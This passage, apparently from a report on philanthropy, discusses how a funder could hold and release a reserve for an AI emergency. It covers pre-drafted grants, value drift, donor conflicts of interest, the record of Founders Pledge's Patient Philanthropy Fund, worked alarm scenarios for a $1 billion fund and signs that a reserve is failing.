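Preparing drafts in advance saves a lot of staff time. If a full investigation takes 15 working days, 40 grants take 600 days, or ten people working for three months. If updating a prepared draft takes two days, two people can finish all 40 in eight weeks. Staff would need to update the drafts every year, because teams lose members and plans go out of date. The learning and capacity budget should pay for this work, including the time grantees spend on planning.

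Some funders already work quickly. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that Longview's fund can make urgent grants within days because it already has money and grantmakers. Coefficient Giving committed far more than $200 million in August 2026 alone, so an organisation with enough staff could realistically grant $200 million in three months.

A recent global health emergency suggests that preparation can matter more than a large reserve. After the US government froze foreign aid in January 2025, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, set up a Rapid Response Fund with another nonprofit, The Life You Can Save. More than 1,300 donors gave over $13 million in about six months, and Founders Pledge passed the money to 13 programmes. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) concludes that "readiness matters as much as intention" and lists research,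 vetting and financial compliance among the work charities can do in advance.

The fund raised its money after the emergency began, but Devex (2025) reports that the initial surge of donations had faded by the time the fund closed in August. An AI emergency might also last for years and need far more than $13 million, so a funder shouldn't rely on new donors to replace a reserve.

The trustees can test all this with little effort by running a yearly drill. They choose one of the drafted grants without warning and measure how long the money takes to reach the grantee's account. If it takes ten weeks, the plan for the first three months is wrong.

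### Keeping the money to its purpose

Value drift becomes more likely the longer a reserve lasts. A reserve has a 59% chance of still having its original purpose after five years at Dickens's yearly rate for individual donors, and about a 98% chance at Trammell's rate for long-lived foundations.

Forethought's discussion of saving for the intelligence explosion suggests that donors could transfer their money to independent foundations, each bound by a constitution, and give up the power to take it back or overrule the trustees. This protects the reserve if donors later lose interest, quarrel with the field, or want to spend the money on themselves. It also replaces a pledge to give later with a completed gift, although the philosopher Leif Wenar, a strong critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he expects Anthropic's staff mostly to honour their pledges anyway.

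The same transfer can also lock in a mistake. If a foundation's 2025 constitution tied its spending to METR's time horizon, it might now have a trigger that nobody could measure reliably. The donor should fix the purpose and a final spending date, but let the trustees replace a trigger if an outside expert agrees that it no longer works. If the new body is a private foundation, it will have to meet the yearly payout rule.

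A final spending date limits drift because later trustees have less time to change course. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that more than a quarter of 524 foundations surveyed were considering a time limit. One of the three main reasons was fear that future generations wouldn't respect the donor's wishes.

Donors can also have a conflict of interest from the start. Suppose half of the $650 million reserve is in AI shares. A law that slowed AI development and lowered the price of those shares by 10% would cost the reserve $32.5 million, more than six times as much as a $5 million grant to campaign for it. Trustees who looked mainly at the size of the fund would have a strong reason to reject the grant. They might also be reluctant to accept that an alarm was real, especially if they owned AI shares themselves.

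The conflict can extend to the organisations that report on AI companies. Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's latest safety policy, has said that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for its potential external reviewers. According to Transformer, METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The nonprofits Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policies on gifts from these companies' employees.

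To reduce the conflict of interest, the funder should publish what the reserve and its trustees own, and let only trustees without AI holdings decide whether a trigger has fired. It should also ask whoever reports the trigger to disclose how much of their funding comes from people with a financial interest in AI. Selling the reserve's AI shares would remove more of the conflict, but the funder would lose the growth that may have been its reason for holding a reserve.

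### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge has run the Patient Philanthropy Fund, a reserve for the long-term future, since November 2021. The fund started with $1 million and held $3.2 million five years later, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*. It invests in a low-cost global share fund. A five-person committee, which includes Trammell, decides when to spend.

The fund has never made a large grant. It makes one small grant a year to keep its procedures working, and the four it has listed total about $12,000. The latest, in September 2025, gave METR $5,393. Founders Pledge also runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which spends its money rather than holding it in reserve. That fund granted $1.67 million to ten grantees in 2025, according to its *GCR Fund Impact Report*.

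The two funds can help each other. Founders Pledge expects the active fund to learn which organisations matter in a crisis, so that the patient fund can send them money quickly. One reader, who had worried that patient philanthropy would neglect staff and institutions, thought this arrangement largely solved the problem.

Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) reported that the fund's investments had gained about 30% since February 2022. It also acknowledged that newer AI forecasts had led some donors to reconsider waiting, and advised them to support both funds. The case for patience relied on much longer periods than an AI funder can use. Founders Pledge wrote that compound returns could multiply a gift 750,000-fold, but that would take 200 years at its assumed return of 7% a year.

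The fund has also attracted less money than its creators hoped. In 2024, they wanted it to reach $10 million within a couple of years. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* no longer recommends the fund, but only because it now relies on evaluators that its own staff have investigated, so the change is not evidence of whether the fund's strategy is good.

According to Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the fund will become independent when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. To have $10 million by November 2031, it would have to grow about 25% a year, including new donations. At 7% a year with no donations, reaching $10 million would take almost 17 years.

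Its website gives no equally clear condition for spending the money. The committee will step in when "an extraordinary time, need, or opportunity arises". That flexibility makes sense for a fund that may wait for centuries and doesn't know what kind of crisis it will face, but it would be a serious weakness in a reserve meant to reduce risks from AI. Reasonable people could disagree about whether METR's findings in November described an extraordinary time, and nothing in the published strategy would settle the disagreement.

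The fund's five-year, $3.2 million record is too short and too small to show whether patience works. It does show that a carefully governed fund can go five years without making a large grant, so an AI funder that wants a different result needs a spending deadline as well as a committee.

### Three histories of a $1 billion fund

Suppose the $1 billion fund's trigger is an outside finding that AI does more than half of the research at a leading AI company, and its independent check is METR's expenditure horizon passing $100,000 on several tasks. The trigger and the check each have an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and η is 1. The figures below ignore investment returns.

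**A true alarm.** The trigger fires in June 2027. The chance that the critical period has begun is now 47%, so the trustees plan to release about half of the reserve. They start with $200 million over three months for grants they have already drafted. In September, the independent check confirms the alarm and the chance rises to 88%. The trustees raise the total release to $570 million, which they finish granting by mid-2028. They keep $80 million in case both tests were wrong, and grant it in 2029 once the danger is beyond doubt.

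**A false alarm.** The trigger fires in June 2027 and the trustees again grant $200 million. This time, the chance falls to 16% at the September check. That would justify releasing only about $107 million in total, so they stop, with $450 million left. If the emergency grants did 60% as much good as the money would have done later, the mistake cost the equivalent of $80 million in later grants. Releasing the whole reserve in June would have cost $260 million.

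If there has been no alarm by the end of 2028, the trustees have to justify waiting again. The blend of forecasts now supports spending about 8% of the reserve a year. The trustees make a new case for holding the rest, and grant $144 million between 2029 and 2031.

| | True alarm | False alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grants, 2027–2028 | $250M | $250M | $250M |
| Learning and capacity | $100M | $100M | $100M |
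| Released because of the alarm | $570M | $200M | $0 |
| Further grants, 2029–2031 | $80M | $100M | $144M |
| Left at the end of 2031 | $0 | $350M | $506M |

The trustees can't be sure whether the critical period has begun. After a false alarm, they may be tempted to ignore the next one, but the reserve can pay for three mistakes of this size. The period may also have begun in a year without an alarm, because the trigger misses one real critical period in five. If the chance was 10% beforehand, a year without an alarm lowers it to 2.4%.

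The policy performs worst if the critical period is very short. In the true alarm, more than half of the $570 million goes out after September 2027. If the important decisions had been made by then, a funder that had emptied its reserve in June would have done more good. A funder that expects a critical period of only a few months should therefore make a larger first release and put more of its money into ordinary grants before any alarm.

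### How a reserve fails

Review papers can reveal that trustees are deferring endlessly. The trustees give the same reason for waiting as last time, but can't name any evidence that would have changed their minds. They may also replace a trigger just before it fires, as when a funder raises its threshold from 16 hours to 40 because the new models were less impressive than expected. The change may be justified, but the trustees should release the first instalment under the old rule before they adopt a new one.

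Trustees can recognize panic spending by who gets the money. In early 2022, when FTX had made funding seem plentiful, some people in effective altruism complained that applicants were pretending to share the movement's goals to get easy grants. An emergency release could attract similar applicants. The trustees should pause and check the latest approvals if more than a fifth of the money is going to groups that weren't on the prepared list, or if staff have stopped asking outsiders to review large grants. Another warning sign is a grantee that accepts twice what it asked for and can't explain how it will use the extra money.

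A reserve may look healthy in every annual report even if the funder can't sell it. A donor with $650 million in a private AI company, or in listed shares under a lock-up, may be unable to pay for a single emergency grant. Every quarter, the funder should calculate how much cash it could get to grantees within 30 days if share prices had halved. If the answer is $60 million, it should plan its response to an alarm around that amount and start converting the rest to cash as soon as it is allowed to sell.
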